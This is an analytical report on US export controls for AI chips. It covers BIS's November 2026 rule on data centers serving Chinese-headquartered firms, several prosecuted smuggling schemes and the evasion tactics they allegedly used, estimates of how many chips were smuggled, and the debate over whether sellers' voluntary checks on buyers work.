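One license requirement applies to sales to Malaysia and the other four added countries, whatever the seller knows about the buyer. BIS exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, but only if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

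The other requirement depends on who uses the computing power and applies to data centers anywhere abroad. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS will review these applications case by case. The American exemption doesn't apply to this requirement, so a seller could ship chips to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a destination license but still need a license because of that company's Chinese customers.

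This goes well beyond the training policy of 2025.

| | AI-training policy, May 2025 | Data-center requirement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training AI models | Any computing, except commercial recommender systems |
| Amount | Any | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Military or weapons purpose | Necessary | Not necessary |
| What the seller must know | Who the training is for and what the model will do | That the data center will provide this much power to these companies |

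The license requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold a year after its servers arrive, the owner, operator or other party making the change must get the license. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing between two linked sites. Companies also can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

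Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS gave them no general assurance that their past conduct was lawful. Instead, according to Morrison Foerster, it made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of such arrangements. An operator accused over a 2025 contract would presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

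BIS did not withdraw those opinions, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by lawyers at Wiley, describes the rule as narrowing them considerably. A provider may still rent out computing power without exporting anything, but the chips now need a license if the provider sells enough of their power to the companies in question.

The ownership checks that BIS recommended in 2025 have also changed status, because BIS now treats "robust due diligence" by data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters as part of complying with the data-center control. BIS also amended part 732 of the EAR, which contains the standing red flags. That part would have needed a change anyway, because red flag 28 came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which has ended.

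### What the threshold means for the example order

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. At 10.2 kilowatts each, the servers would draw just under 1 megawatt before cooling.

The Malaysian cloud company's order for 1,024 chips comes to about 16.2 million TPP. The seller needs a license for Malaysia in any case. If the company plans to rent all the chips to firms with Chinese headquarters, the order also exceeds the data-center threshold by about a third. If it plans to rent 500 to a Beijing group's subsidiary and the rest to Malaysian banks, the Chinese share is 7.9 million TPP and the data-center requirement does not apply. If the Beijing group later expands to 800 chips, its share would rise to 12.6 million TPP, and the cloud company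 would need a license before making the change.

Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each are a less certain case. BIS refers to power supplied to "an entity", which could mean each customer counts separately. Morrison Foerster describes a combined total across the companies a data center serves, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping those customers' computing apart from everyone else's. A cautious operator would add the two customers' totals together.

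The guidance's 10-megawatt threshold measured the size of the data center, regardless of its customers. A site of that size can hold roughly ten times the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so it could need a license after renting a tenth of its capacity to Chinese companies. The 3-megawatt site in the example is well below the old threshold but can easily exceed the new one. As chips become more energy-efficient, the new threshold will correspond to even fewer megawatts.

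### The argument over the burden

Companies were complaining about the work before the rule appeared. A week earlier, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposed steps to keep the compliance burden manageable and described a Commerce Department that was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That combination is difficult for a small distributor, which faces severe penalties under a standard as loose as "high probability" and has fewer chances to ask BIS what the standard means.

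The government argues that restricting chip purchases achieves little if the same company can rent the chips. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. In the rule, BIS argued that large amounts of computing power could help train and run models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the closing of loopholes that he said China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

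The government is right about the gap, because a Chinese company training a large model needs computing power and has little reason to care who owns the data center. The new test is also easier to apply in one respect. A provider can count chips and look up a parent company, while under the 2025 policy it had to guess whether a model would end up with a military-intelligence agency.

The exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, means cloud providers must again do some guessing. BIS exempted these systems because it does not think they pose the same threat. But a large shopping or video company may also develop language models, and could do so on the same rented servers that run its recommender system. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 explained that a cloud provider cannot see which application its customer is running. A provider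 that wants to use the exception will have to find out what the customer is running or rely on the customer's word.

Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. They may also need to persuade officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which, according to BIS, wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

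## What the smuggling cases show about the checks

Since February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have described several schemes to divert AI servers, most of them to China. Their accounts are detailed enough to consider what a seller following the guidance would have noticed, though much of what they describe is still alleged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions by December 2026. Those cases had led to some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

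### Smugglers with American addresses

In three of the US cases, the company that obtained the chips was in the United States, which supports BIS's advice to check domestic customers as closely as foreign ones.

The Florida case looks like it would have been the easiest to catch. Prosecutors say four people used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand from September 2023 to November 2025. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real-estate transaction, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. Tampa Free Press' *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling* valued the chips at nearly $3.9 million. A seller who followed BIS's advice to compare the order with the customer's business would have asked why a realtor needed hundreds of data-center chips.

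But prosecutors say the seller was part of the scheme. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the four, Brian Raymond, was the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. He allegedly supplied them to the others. Red flags don't stop a seller who wants the chips to go to China. Raymond's own supplier could have asked who the next customer was, but would have had to trust his answer.

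In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Their company, ALX Solutions, was founded soon after the October 2022 controls. A customer's age is the first thing BIS tells sellers to check, but that alone would have proved little. The destination would not have helped either, because the shipping labels gave Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said exports to either country did not require a license at the time. A seller would have had to ask where the chips would be installed and confirm the answer with the data center.

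In the Texas investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Dallas Express reported that Hsu and the company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. None of the guidance's eleven red flags concerns the source of a customer's money, which a bank would see but a supplier might not.

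Two more businessmen were in custody by December 2025. Arnold & Porter (2025) identified them as Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both have been charged with conspiracy. Such companies normally buy servers, so a seller would have learned less from their line of business than from Janford's. Questions about the end user and the installation address would have been more useful.

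### False papers and willing insiders

A written assurance can't guarantee where servers will go, but a case in Singapore shows that an allegedly false one can lead to fraud charges. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming with fraud. According to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025), Li allegedly lied to a server supplier in 2023 about a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors later added charges that the men had deceived two server makers, Dell and Supermicro, about where the servers would end up. The men had promised that the servers would go only to authorized recipients, according to the charge sheets quoted in Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

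The sellers apparently had a promise much like the one BIS would later recommend, but the servers went on to Malaysia anyway. Singapore Law Watch put the amounts at about $250 million in the case against Wei and Woon and $140 million in Li's, and reported that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. Confirmation from a data center, or a visit after delivery, would have been harder to fake than a signature. Still, the false promise gave prosecutors grounds for charges. The case continues, and *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported that Wei received nine more charges in July 2026, three of them for money laundering.

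The largest American case gives more reason to doubt the checks. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China, together with Steven Chang of its Taiwan office and a broker, Willy Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and false documents named it as the end user. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, as BIS was publishing the guidance.

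One of the eleven red flags fits this buyer closely. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the indictment's description of a company that "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. In eight-chip servers that each draw 10.2 kilowatts, those chips would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, ten times the level at which BIS wants data centers to get extra scrutiny. Few sites in the region could supply that, and a seller could have checked with the electricity company. But the people pushing the orders through included a board member of the seller, Supermicro, and they allegedly set out to deceive its compliance staff, among others.

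Counting servers during site visits was also a weak test. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the customer's storage sites. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working replicas, because the real servers had already gone to China, and that Sun helped prepare some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. An auditor who insisted on seeing the servers run, or asked why such expensive machines were sitting unused, would have been harder to fool.

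Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in 2027, and Chang is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive calls it a victim, but its own reviews have not been very reassuring. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a 2024 review, conducted while the alleged scheme was under way, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. A second review, completed in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known.

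In a similar case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, one of them from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China.

An inspection seems to have worked better at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025 after visiting its data centers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". But Megaspeed had already bought many chips by then. Reporting cited by Epoch AI put its imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia chips through November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000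 may be in China or elsewhere, and Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

### How many chips were smuggled

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

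A newer estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its median total is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, then subtracts an allowance for false or exaggerated allegations and adds one for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

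The known cases behind the first method are very unequal in size and in quality.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment; one guilty plea since |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Gap between reported imports and Nvidia's count |
| Singapore fraud charges | about 15,600 | about 15,600 | Criminal charges |
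| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea agreement |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | Criminal charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Criminal charges |

A few smaller cases from press reports bring the total to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of that, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

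The allowance for undetected smuggling matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be comparable to those for server smuggling.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. The agreement between the estimates gives them only limited support, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's model of the gray market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median would be a little under a quarter of that.

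Trade statistics provide more independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records also differ for innocent reasons, and these cover only one route, but the size of the gap makes it unlikely that smuggling was trivial.

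### Whether voluntary checks can work

These cases and estimates don't measure how well the guidance worked. Janford's alleged smuggling and Li's alleged fraud both began in 2023, and the conduct in Hsu's case ended in May 2025, the month BIS published the guidance. The estimates can't show a change after that month because Epoch AI used assumptions about supply and demand to divide its annual figures into shorter periods. No public count exists of the sales that companies refused, and even a large number would be hard to interpret, since a buyer turned away by one distributor can try a less careful one.

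Critics object that voluntary checks rely on sellers who lose revenue when they turn customers away. A distributor who asks too many questions may lose an order worth millions to a competitor. Nvidia's handling of export compliance has strengthened this objection. After lawmakers questioned Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, in early December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks concluded that the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge and that Teter had denied it.

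The other part of the objection is that BIS has too few inspectors to make up for careless sellers. Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would amount to 35,000 servers at eight chips each, and an inspection covers one site on one day. Commerce inspected Supermicro's customer only about seven months after the $510 million in servers had gone to China, and Singapore's police needed a tip. More inspectors would help, but they would also need to arrive sooner and check more than labels.

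The best argument for relying on sellers to check buyers is that sellers know their customers better than anyone else does. A server maker sees the order, talks to the buyer's engineers and may install the machines, while BIS may never see a sale that needs no license. Buyers' written answers also help prosecutors later build a case against a buyer who signed a false statement or a seller who accepted one that made no sense.

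Huang accepts part of the criticism. Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of diversion, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had now acknowledged smuggling to China for the first time. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia already had a team looking for red flags and had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. Nvidia has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate its chips. This could show where a server is after an audit ends, which paperwork can't. But Huang argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government.

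Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether such companies could be trusted with the technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS had already moved partway toward such oversight. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the transit countries in most of these cases.

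The checks look worth doing against crude schemes. A web search should have been enough to rule out Janford. The checks are much weaker when the seller's own people are involved, as they allegedly were in the case with by far the most chips. Companies can reduce that risk without new rules by having someone outside sales approve large orders and by sending auditors whom the salespeople did not choose.

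What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed may become the first prominent test of whether a seller's records can be used against it. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. If the letters warned Nvidia about Megaspeed, investigators will want to compare their dates with those of Nvidia's inspection reports and later sales.
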